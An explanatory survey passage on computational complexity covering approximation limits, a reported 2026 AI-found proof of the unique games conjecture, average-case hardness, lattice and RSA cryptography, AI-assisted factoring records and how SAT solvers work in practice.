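Max-3-SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes a given clause false only when all three entries are false, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A program can guarantee at least this fraction without relying on chance by setting the variables one at a time. For each variable, it calculates how many clauses would be true on average under each value if the remaining variables were set at random, and picks the value with the higher average. The average never falls, so the finished assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses.

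Håstad proved in 1997 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum number of true clauses unless P = NP. He strengthened the PCP theorem so that each test reads three bits and checks whether their sum is odd or even. If the original answer is yes, some assignment passes almost all the tests, and if it is no, no assignment passes much more than half. Each test can be written as four clauses that each rule out one forbidden setting of the three bits, so an assignment that fails the test makes exactly one of them false. If half the tests fail, one clause in eight is false and 7/8 are true.

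A polynomial-time algorithm that always satisfied 88% of the clauses would therefore put 3-SAT in P. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* that Håstad's limit applies even to formulas that can be fully satisfied. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm an AI system finds can beat coin tosses by any fixed margin on the hardest formulas. On many other formulas, ordinary solvers satisfy every clause.

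### Max-Cut and the random hyperplane

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a network's dots into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Assigning each dot to a group by coin toss puts half the lines between the groups on average. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the guaranteed ratio to the maximum possible number of lines from about 0.5 to 0.878.

Their algorithm first solves an easier version of the problem, called a relaxation. If the dots in one group are labeled +1 and the rest −1, a line between dots with labels a and b adds (1 − ab)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. Goemans and Williamson replaced each label with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in n-dimensional space, and the product ab with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method,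 finds the best arrows in polynomial time, up to a tiny error. The original problem is the special case in which all the arrows lie along one line, so the best total for arrows is at least the size of the best cut.

For a triangle, the best cut has two lines. In the relaxation, the best arrows point 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so each of the three lines adds 0.75, and the relaxation's value is 2.25.

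The algorithm splits the arrows into two groups by cutting the space in half with a random hyperplane through the origin. Two arrows at an angle θ land on different sides with probability θ/180°, because the hyperplane crosses the plane containing both arrows in a random line through the origin. The guarantee comes from comparing this probability with the amount that the line joining the pair in the graph added to the relaxation.

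| Angle | Chance of cutting the line | Amount in the relaxation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.6667 | 0.7500 | 0.8889 |
| 133.6° | 0.7420 | 0.8446 | 0.8786 |
| 150° | 0.8333 | 0.9330 | 0.8932 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is lowest at about 133.6°, where it is about 0.878, and it is above 1 for angles below 90°. Summing over all the lines shows that the average cut is at least 0.878 times the value of the relaxation, and therefore of the best cut. In the triangle, each line has a 2/3 chance of being cut, so the average cut is 2, the best possible.

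For three decades, nobody knew whether a better algorithm could achieve a ratio of 0.9 for Max-Cut. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best NP-hardness result before OpenAI's proof applied only to ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. For vertex cover, NP-hardness had been proved only for ratios below √2, or about 1.41, while the simple algorithm achieves 2.

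### Unique games

Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about unique games in 2002 to close gaps like these. A unique game consists of a network of dots joined by lines, a fixed set of labels, and a one-to-one matching of labels for each line. For any label at one end of a line, only one label at the other end agrees with the matching. The goal is to label the dots so that the labels agree with the matchings on as many lines as possible.

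Suppose each of three dots x, y and z gets a label of 0, 1 or 2, and 2 + 1 counts as 0. The lines between them require y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and z = x + 1. If x is 0, the first two lines force y = 1 and z = 2, so the third line fails. The same happens for the other values of x, so the best labelling satisfies two of the three lines. Max-Cut is a unique game with two labels in which every line requires its ends to differ.

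A program can quickly recognize a game in which some labelling satisfies every line. It tries each label on one dot, and the matchings determine all the others. But if even the best labelling breaks 1% of the lines, an early wrong label can make the later ones wrong too. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states Khot's conjecture that, for any ε above 0, it is NP-hard to tell games in which a labelling can satisfy a share 1 − ε of the lines from games in which none can satisfy even a share ε. The number of labels may depend on ε. For ε = 1%, a program would have to tell games where some labelling satisfies 99% of the lines from games where none satisfies even 1%.

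Many researchers doubted the conjecture. *Mathematics of Data Science*, from July 2026, still named sum-of-squares, a hierarchy of stronger semidefinite relaxations, as one of the most likely ways to refute it. The failed search for an algorithm was no better evidence for the conjecture than it had been for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but this time the assumption was true.

### OpenAI's proof

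OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 among results on 372 problem families. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried. Rumours had circulated for weeks before the release. When Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, received a text message about the proof on 11 September, he at first thought it was a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

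The proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. It turns a satisfiable formula into a game in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the lines, and an unsatisfiable formula into one in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ. OpenAI formalized the whole argument in Lean, including the PCP theorem and Håstad's result on sums of three bits.

Reductions like this store each label as a long table and test the table by comparing pairs of entries. A correct table must pass almost every test, a table that encodes no label must often fail, and each test must match the possible values of the two entries one to one. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the code that OpenAI's model devised for this purpose. The code uses a nonlinear rule C to turn a long string x into a label C(x). The test adds random noise to x, which rarely changes C(x), so correct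 tables almost always pass. But any large enough family of independent linear measurements of the string detects the noise at least one time in eight, which exposes tables built from many such measurements. An earlier theorem by Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra covers the simpler tables that remain. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the code "some alien craziness" in a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

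The reduction turns a formula of size n into a much larger game, whose size N is about n^C. Xie notes that C and the number of labels grow like a tower of exponentials as the noise gets weaker. This is why the theorem does not conflict with an algorithm that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer published in 2010. For small ε, their algorithm handles games of size N in time exponential in a small power of N. Because C is so large, running it on the translated formula does not give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out polynomial-time approximation algorithms, but not slower ones that still take far fewer than 2^N steps.

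According to Xie, the model's prompt asked about the limits of semidefinite programming, and the conjecture came up as a step on the way. The release also contains proofs of the main applications that don't use unique games. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists direct reductions showing that it is NP-hard to beat 0.878 for Max-Cut or to achieve any fixed ratio below 2 for vertex cover, even in networks without weights. Achieving any constant ratio is NP-hard for Min-UnCut, which asks for a division that leaves as few lines as possible uncut. Moshkovitz also reports a direct proof for constraint problems in general.

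### What the theorem fixes

In a constraint satisfaction problem such as Max-3-SAT or Max-Cut, each constraint involves a few variables with a fixed range of values, and the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Every such problem has a basic semidefinite relaxation, which assigns a vector to each variable and gives each constraint its own probabilities for the settings of its variables. These probabilities must match the angles between the vectors, but no single assignment has to fit them all. The relaxation can therefore have a higher value than the best assignment, and the worst ratio between the two is called the integrality ratio.

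Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the unique games conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than the integrality ratio on any of these problems. He also gave a general algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to that ratio. The conjecture has been a theorem since October, so the limit now depends only on P ≠ NP. An AI system that found a polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of 0.88 for Max-Cut, including one based on a fixed level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, would prove P = NP. Other results that assumed the conjecture now also depend only on P ≠ NP. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) contains such results on dividing a network into three groups and on a quantum version of Max-Cut.

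Raghavendra's theorem does not give the value of the ratio, and his algorithm is far too slow to use because it tries a vast list of ways to turn arrows into assignments. Max-SAT, which allows clauses of any length, shows how much this leaves to find out. A random assignment satisfies only half of the one-variable clauses, so 7/8 is no longer automatic. Brakensiek and colleagues correct and extend a 2001 formula by Eran Halperin and Uri Zwick, which has two large families of variables, X and Y, and three types of clause:

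- not-X, with total weight 17
- X1 or X2 or X3 or not-Y, with total weight 30
- Y1 or Y2 or Y3 or Y4, with total weight 12

The relaxation satisfies all the long clauses and about 77% of the short ones, for a value of 55.1. The best actual assignment makes about 34% of the X variables and 44% of the Y variables true, for a value of 48.2. The ratio is 0.8756, just above 7/8. With help from ChatGPT, Brakensiek and colleagues added clauses of other lengths and lowered the ratio to 0.8734, so a 7/8 guarantee for Max-SAT is impossible unless P = NP. The best proved guarantee for an algorithm is 0.7968, and another algorithm has a conjectured guarantee of 0.8434. An AI system could still find an algorithm with a guarantee between 0.7968 and 0.8734.

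All these ratios describe the worst input. On a particular network, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm may find a cut with 98% of the relaxation's value, which proves the cut is within 2% of the best. The theorem shows only that, if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm falls short on some networks, which may be very different from the ones people need to divide. In practice, heuristics often find much better solutions than these worst-case ratios.

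### The closest vector problem

Two months before the unique games proof, another OpenAI result showed that the closest vector problem in geometry is hard to approximate even very roughly. The problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a target. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors.

The given vectors can make this difficult even in two dimensions. The vectors (7, 5) and (10, 7) generate every point with whole-number coordinates, so the nearest one to (0.2, −0.1) is (0, 0). But a program using these vectors writes the target as −2.4 × (7, 5) + 1.7 × (10, 7). Rounding the multipliers to −2 and 2 gives (6, 4), which is about 32 times as far from the target as (0, 0) is. In two dimensions a program can easily find better vectors, but in n dimensions the known polynomial-time methods guarantee only ratios close to exponential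 in n.

In August 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that approximation is hard within a factor of n^c for some fixed c above 0. Earlier results had shown hardness only for factors that grow more slowly than every power of n. Yuen (2026) stresses in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new result does not depend on a conjecture like unique games. It is one of the ten results that Aaronson discusses in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. The tokens used to solve all ten problems cost about $2,000, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

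The exponent c probably cannot go above 1/2. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2004 that at a factor of about √n, a program can also quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, which almost nobody expects of an NP-hard problem. Lattice cryptography relies on larger factors, and on random lattices rather than the hardest ones.

### The travelling salesman: where room remains

For the travelling salesman problem, the best approximation an efficient algorithm can guarantee depends on which distances are allowed. If the distances can be arbitrary, finding a tour within any fixed ratio of the shortest is NP-hard. The metric version requires that travelling through a third city is never shorter than going directly.

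| Distances | Best proved ratio | NP-hard to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | none | every ratio |
| Metric | 1.5 − 10^−34 | 123/122, or 1.0082 |
| Number of links between points of a network | 89/64, or 1.3906 | 1153/1152, or 1.0009 |
| Straight lines in the plane | as close to 1 as one likes | only the exact answer |

A ratio of 2 is easy to achieve for the metric version. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities. It is shorter than the best tour, because the tour still connects the cities after one leg is removed. Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026), in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*, recall that following every road of the tree twice, while skipping cities already visited, gives a tour. Skipping never adds distance, so this tour is at most twice as long as the tree.

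In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently lowered the ratio to 1.5. A round trip along every road needs an even number of roads at each city, and doubling the whole tree achieves this but adds more length than necessary. They instead added the shortest set of roads that pairs up the cities with an odd number of roads in the tree. The best tour, shortened to visit only those cities, splits into two such pairings, and the shorter one is at most half as long as the tour. The tree and the pairing together are therefore at most 1.5 times as long as the best tour.

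Nobody improved on 1.5 for the metric version until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by about 10^−36. Leonid Gurvits, Klein and Jonathan Leake have since increased the improvement to about 10^−34. On a tour around the Earth, this improvement would be far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. It matters because it shows that 1.5 is not a natural limit.

Many researchers expect that the best tour is never more than 4/3 times the value of a certain relaxation of the problem. This relaxation may use fractions of roads, provided that roads worth at least two in total cross every division of the cities into two groups. The bound is called the four-thirds conjecture, and some inputs reach it (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026, *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP*). Even if the conjecture is true, an algorithm that doesn't measure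 its tours against this relaxation might achieve a ratio better than 4/3, and the NP-hardness results rule out only ratios below 1.0082.

Progress is faster when the distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path through a network. In November 2026, *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the approximation ratio from 7/5 to 89/64, the first improvement in 14 years. Earlier methods grouped removable links in pairs and deleted at most one from each pair. The new algorithm uses larger groups of links that meet at one point, and it can delete a whole group if it adds two links to reconnect the network. If every point has four links and the network stays connected after losing any three points, the ratio is 1.3.

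Azarmehr and Behnezhad's own result concerns how much of the input an algorithm has to read. A table of distances between n cities has about n² entries. Their algorithm reads only n^(2−ε) of them, for some fixed ε above 0, and estimates the length of the shortest tour to within a factor slightly below 2. Whether this was possible had been an open problem for two decades. Yu Chen, Sampath Kannan and Sanjeev Khanna had already proved that estimating the length to within some small constant factor requires reading on the order of n² entries. That bound counts only the entries an algorithm reads, so it would hold even if P = NP.

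## Do hard problems stay hard on typical inputs?

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that an AI system will fail on a typical input, or that a randomly chosen encryption key is safe. Showing either requires separate assumptions about random inputs. Lattice problems provide some of the best evidence for such assumptions, but in November 2026 Anthropic released an algorithm, found by AI, that weakened part of that evidence.

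### An NP-complete problem that is usually easy

Three-colouring is the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the dots of a network so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. It is NP-complete, yet a simple program gets it right on almost every random network. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a line joins each pair of dots. Four dots that are all joined to one another need four colours, so the program can answer "no" as soon as it finds such a group. In a network of 4,000 dots, it splits the dots into 1,000 separate groups of four and checks each one. A group has all six of its lines with probability 1/64, so the chance that no group has all six is (63/64)^1000, or less than one in six million.

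This does not contradict the reduction from 3-SAT to three-colouring, which produces networks with a very particular structure that coin tosses almost never create.

A claim about typical inputs has to specify how the inputs are distributed. A problem is hard on average for a given distribution if every polynomial-time program, including randomized ones, fails on at least 1/n^c of the inputs of length n, for some fixed c. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would make any problem in NP hard in this sense, and the usual reductions probably can't show it. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in 2003 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if there were such a reduction from an NP-complete problem with all its queries fixed in advance.

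### One-way functions

Encryption needs more than average-case hardness, because the person who creates a hard instance must also know its solution. A one-way function f makes this possible because it is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Formally, a polynomial-time program can compute f(x) from x, but any polynomial-time program given f(x) for a random n-bit x has less than a 1/n^c chance of finding any input that f maps to the same output, for every fixed c, once n is large enough.

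Multiplication is a candidate one-way function. The schoolbook method multiplies two random 1,000-bit primes in about a million steps, but no published method for ordinary computers can recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. HLF Foundation's *Cryptography* mentions that the existence of one-way functions is an open problem. If they exist, then P ≠ NP, because a program can quickly check a proposed input by computing f. It is unknown whether P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist.

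### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in which problems are hard on typical inputs. No theorem has ruled out any of them. Impagliazzo imagined a teacher who tries to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss with problems whose answers the teacher can check, and an AI system can take Gauss's place.

In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds. The AI system can solve any problem the teacher can set, provided the polynomial bounding the algorithm's running time is small.

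In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but hard instances are so rare that the teacher needs about as long to find one as the AI system needs to solve it. The system could solve nearly every scheduling or circuit design problem that comes up in practice and could also break encryption, so P ≠ NP would have little practical effect.

In Pessiland, some problems are hard on typical inputs, but one-way functions do not exist. The teacher can draw a problem at random that neither the AI system nor the teacher can solve. An AI system would fail at many useful tasks, and nobody would have secure encryption. The system could still be very good at prediction. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions, a program can predict the next output of an efficient random process about as well as the earlier outputs allow.

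In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so the teacher can set a problem the AI system cannot solve and then reveal the answer. People who already share a secret key can communicate securely, and anyone can sign documents. But public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, is impossible. Cryptomania adds public-key encryption, so the teacher and another pupil can agree on a secret while the AI system listens to every word.

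Online payments depend on our living in Cryptomania. Willison (2026) quotes a July post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since standards bodies are still choosing replacements for today's public-key systems. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

### From the hardest input to a random one

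For some problems, a program that works on typical inputs would also give a program that works on all of them. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 how this works for the permanent. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Suppose a program computes permanents modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101) and is right for 99% of matrices, but fails on this one. One can add a random matrix to it once, twice and three times, and give the program the three sums. With the random matrix (5, 7) and (2, 3), the sums are:

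- (6, 9) and (5, 7), with permanent 87
- (11, 16) and (7, 10), with permanent 222, or 20 modulo 101
- (16, 23) and (9, 13), with permanent 415, or 11 modulo 101

The permanent is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, the number of times one adds the random matrix. Its value at t = 0 is therefore three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 261 − 60 + 11 = 212, which is 10 modulo 101, the correct answer. Each sum on its own is a uniformly random matrix, so the program gets all three right at least 97% of the time. An n × n matrix requires n + 1 sums.

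Nobody knows how to check a claimed permanent quickly, so this does not give a one-way function. Encryption needs a problem in NP. Miklós Ajtai found a suitable one in 1996, and *Structured lattices and their applications to security* (2026) dates the study of lattice-based cryptography from that work. Ajtai's problem is to take many random lists of n numbers and find small whole-number multipliers, not all zero, that make the multiplied lists add up to zero modulo q.

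A solver for Ajtai's random problem could be used to find short vectors in any lattice. Given a lattice, a program draws random noise spread widely enough that its position within the lattice's basic cell is almost uniformly random. Rounding that position to a grid gives a random list of numbers, whatever the lattice. The program collects many such lists, and the solver finds small multipliers for them. Applying the same multipliers to the noise and the rounding errors, then adding the results, gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones the program started with. Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors, down to a limit.

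Most lattice encryption uses a related problem called learning with errors. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026) gives an example with two secret numbers. Anyone can solve 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14 to get a = 2 and b = 3. If small errors change the right-hand sides to 14 and 13, the same calculation gives a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. Real systems have hundreds of unknowns and work with remainders, and the errors grow with each step of solving by elimination.

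*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024, revised from a 2005 paper) proves that an efficient solver for learning with errors would give a quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. *Public-Key Cryptosystems from the Worst-Case Shortest Vector Problem* (Peikert, 2008) gives a version of this reduction that needs no quantum computer.

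These reductions show that if the worst instances are hard, the random ones are too, but they don't prove that the worst ones are hard. Lattice encryption relies on the hardness of approximating short vectors within a factor polynomial in n. At such factors this problem, like the closest vector problem, is probably not NP-hard, so even a proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that lattice encryption is secure. The main evidence that the approximation is hard is that known polynomial-time algorithms achieved only factors exponential in n, as Aaronson noted in *That IACR preprint* (2024).

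### What changed for lattices in November 2026

The encryption standards use structured lattices because the algebraic symmetry of these lattices allows much shorter keys. *SVP∞ Is NP-Hard for Power-of-two Cyclotomic Ideals* (2026) notes that similar reductions exist for structured lattices, but only from worst-case problems on lattices that are also structured.

On 30 November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for some of these structured problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps, only slightly more than polynomial, where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems no longer count as hard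 for quantum computers. The reductions for structured lattices are still correct, but there is now much less reason to think the worst-case problems they start from are hard for a quantum computer.

The algorithm does not threaten current systems. ML-KEM, the main US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, has n = 256. If all the hidden factors were 1, n^(log2 n) would be 256^8, or 2^64, and a large quantum computer might manage that many operations. But CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version, which makes the new attack far slower than older ones at this size. Stronger versions of ML-KEM keep n at 256 and add components, which steeply increases the attack's running time. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises organizations that use the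 standards to do nothing for now.

The evidence that unstructured lattices are hard became stronger. Anthropic reported no better attacks on them, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for their security. Three companion papers also improved the theory. One of them, as listed in *人类最强加密防线被破解* (每日天使, 2026), bases public-key encryption on the difficulty of estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a factor of roughly n, without a quantum reduction.

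CIRG also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and come from the refutation of the ETH, so the algorithms for 3-SAT have already had consequences for problems on random inputs.

### Planted clique

Planted clique has no such reduction to support it. Suppose a network has a million dots, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether a line joins them. A clique is a set of dots that are all joined to one another. The largest one that arises by chance in a network of n dots has at most about 2 × log2(n) dots, which is 40 here. A larger clique can be planted by choosing k dots at random and joining them all to one another. If k is somewhat above 40, the planted clique is almost certainly the largest, so exhaustive search can find it, but there are about 10^192 sets of 40 dots to try.

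A large planted clique is easy to find. Each dot has 500,000 lines, give or take 500. With k = 10,000, every member of the clique has about 5,000 extra lines and stands out. With k = 1,000, a member has only about 500 extra lines, which is within normal variation. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed in 1998 that a program can still find cliques of around √n dots by treating the network as a matrix and computing its leading eigenvectors, which combine the small excesses of all the members.

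*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) gives better algorithms for cliques of around √n dots, but reports that no polynomial-time method is known for much smaller ones despite decades of effort. The evidence it lists against such a method consists of limits on particular families of algorithms, such as sum-of-squares relaxations. Limits of this type also supported the 3SUM hypothesis until an algorithm from outside the restricted model refuted it. The refutation of the ETH has no direct effect here, because exhaustive search already takes only n^(O(log n)) steps.

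Researchers have reduced planted clique to many problems in data analysis, including finding communities in networks, so if small planted cliques are hard to find, those problems are hard too. The data in these problems can contain enough information to reveal a pattern that every known fast method misses.

### Learning a hidden rule from noisy examples

In the problem of learning parity with noise, the rule to be learned is simple to state but apparently hard to learn. The secret rule picks some of the n bits in a string and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A learner sees random strings with the rule's outputs, some of which have been flipped at random, and has to work out which bits the rule picks.

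Suppose the rule uses the first and third of three bits, and the examples are 110 with output 1, 011 with output 1, and 111 with output 0. The first and last examples differ only in the third bit and have different outputs, so the third bit matters. Given that, the second example shows that the second bit does not matter, and the first example then shows that the first bit does. For n bits, elimination finds the relevant bits in about n³ steps.

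A single wrong output can make elimination fail completely. If the output for 111 is changed to 1, elimination gives a rule in which only the second bit matters, which is wrong about all three bits. With 500 bits and a 10% chance that each output is wrong, two thousand examples are enough to identify the rule in principle, because the right rule agrees with about 90% of them and every other rule with far fewer. But there are 2^500 rules to test. Elimination on 500 examples works only if all their outputs are correct, which has a probability of about 10^−23. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method in 2000, but it still takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for n bits.

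Regev describes learning with errors as an extension of this problem to larger remainders, so the lattice reductions are evidence that learning from noisy examples can be hard. Those reductions don't cover parity itself, where the only remainders are 0 and 1.

The training method matters too. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that relies on averages over many examples gets almost no information about which rule is right. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights according to such averages. They therefore struggle with large random parities even when the examples contain no errors, a case that Gaussian elimination solves easily.

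If one-way functions exist, there are functions that a modest neural network could compute with the right weights, but no AI system could find those weights efficiently from examples, whatever its training method. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such functions as small circuits with a secret key. No polynomial-time program can tell their outputs from coin tosses, even if it chooses the inputs. Later work showed that any one-way function is enough to build them. Text and images are not encrypted in this way, so the theorem doesn't prevent an AI system from learning from them.

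### Factoring records and faster code

Cryptography tests these assumptions in practice, because people constantly attack it. RSA, a widely used public-key system, is secure only if factoring is hard. Factoring is probably not NP-complete. Its yes-or-no version asks whether a number has a factor below a given size, and the number's prime factorization proves the answer either way. If this problem were NP-complete, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a proof that can be checked quickly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

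The best published method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes far less than exponential time. Its standard formula gives these rough estimates of the work for numbers of different sizes:

| Size of the number | Publicly factored | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 7 |
| 1,024 bits | no | 200 |
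| 2,048 bits | no | 230 billion |

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes both September records. Eric Lu of Cognition used its agent Devin to factor an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit one. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of such processors.

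Faster software reduces the constant factor but does not change how quickly the work grows. If new code ran 1,000 times faster than the code that set the 2020 factoring record, a 1,024-bit number would take less time to factor than the 829-bit one did. A 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys, would still take about 230 million times as long as the 829-bit one did, a gap that only a better algorithm could close.

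### New attacks and what should follow

AI systems have also found new methods of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the model Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and find a new attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affects systems in use. Green's post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that such findings differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and a Lean proof can help verify it, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

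On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about further weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are not just a matter of faster software. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the new US standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have not named the affected systems or published their methods, so outsiders cannot calculate how the attacks' running times grow. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

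Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the US National Security Agency disputes reports that it asked the companies to pause their research on breaking codes. Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), published the day before the joint statement. She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully, but sees no reason to assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

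CIRG asks AI companies to report their failed attacks as well, including what they tried and how much effort they spent. Cryptographers have no proof that any of these systems is secure, so they depend on records of failed attacks. A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless they know how much effort went into it.

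## Why can many NP-hard problems be solved in practice?

Outside cryptography, where people choose hard inputs on purpose, most inputs to NP-hard problems come from business, engineering or nature. Fortnow (2022), in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, observes that these tend not to be the hardest cases. Programs now solve many logical formulas with millions of variables, and they can find a route through tens of thousands of stops and prove that it is the shortest. No known program does this quickly on every input. Each successful method relies on a feature that many practical inputs share, and it can slow down enormously on inputs without that feature.

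### Learning from conflicts

Most modern programs for satisfiability, called SAT solvers, use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah proposed in 1996. Older programs guessed one variable at a time and backed up whenever a clause became false. A CDCL solver also works out why the clause became false and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause. Take a formula with four clauses:

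- (b or c)
- (not-c or d)
- (not-a or not-d or e)
- (not-a or not-d or not-e)

Suppose the solver guesses that a is true and then that b is true. Neither guess forces any other value. The solver then guesses that c is true. The second clause now forces d to be true, and the third forces e to be true, which makes the fourth clause false.

The solver traces the conflict backwards. The fourth clause failed because a, d and e were all true, and e was true only because a and d were. So a and d cannot both be true, and the solver adds the clause (not-a or not-d), which rules out a quarter of all assignments. The conflict did not depend on the guess about b, so the solver goes back to the point where it had guessed only a. The new clause makes d false, the second clause then makes c false, and the first makes b true. All four clauses now hold, whatever e is.

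On a large formula a solver may learn millions of clauses. It regularly deletes the less useful ones, restarts the search with the rest, and gives priority to guessing variables that took part in recent conflicts. This works well when most conflicts have short explanations. A formula that describes a computer chip, for example, has a group of variables for each part of the chip and few links between groups, so a conflict inside one part often has a short explanation. But this grouping cannot fully explain why solvers work well in practice, because Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that CDCL can still take exponential time on formulas with such groups.

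Better software accounts for much of the progress. Armin Biere, a developer of the solver Kissat, ran past competition winners on the same computers and the same inputs from 2022. The 2016 winner solved 237 of them, and the 2021 winner solved 284. At the 2026 SAT Competition, the main-track winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetry, and solved 276 inputs within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). A parallel solver solved 300 inputs with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per input, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds, which is five times as much processor time.

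### Formulas that defeat CDCL

In the example, the solver got its new clause by merging the third and fourth clauses, which differ only in e and not-e. This kind of merging is called resolution, and every clause that CDCL learns follows from earlier ones by resolution. If a formula has no solution, the solver's run amounts to a resolution proof that none exists, so the run cannot be shorter than the shortest such proof.

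Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the pigeonhole formulas, which encode fitting n + 1 pigeons into n holes, one per hole, have only exponentially long resolution proofs. The bound is on resolution, so a program that uses another kind of reasoning can avoid it. For instance, a symmetry-breaking tool can detect that the pigeons are interchangeable and add clauses that fix their order, which can make the contradiction easy to find.

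Formulas about whether sums of bits are odd or even cause similar trouble. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that CDCL can need exponentially large proofs for them, while Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time, though it can handle only constraints of this type.

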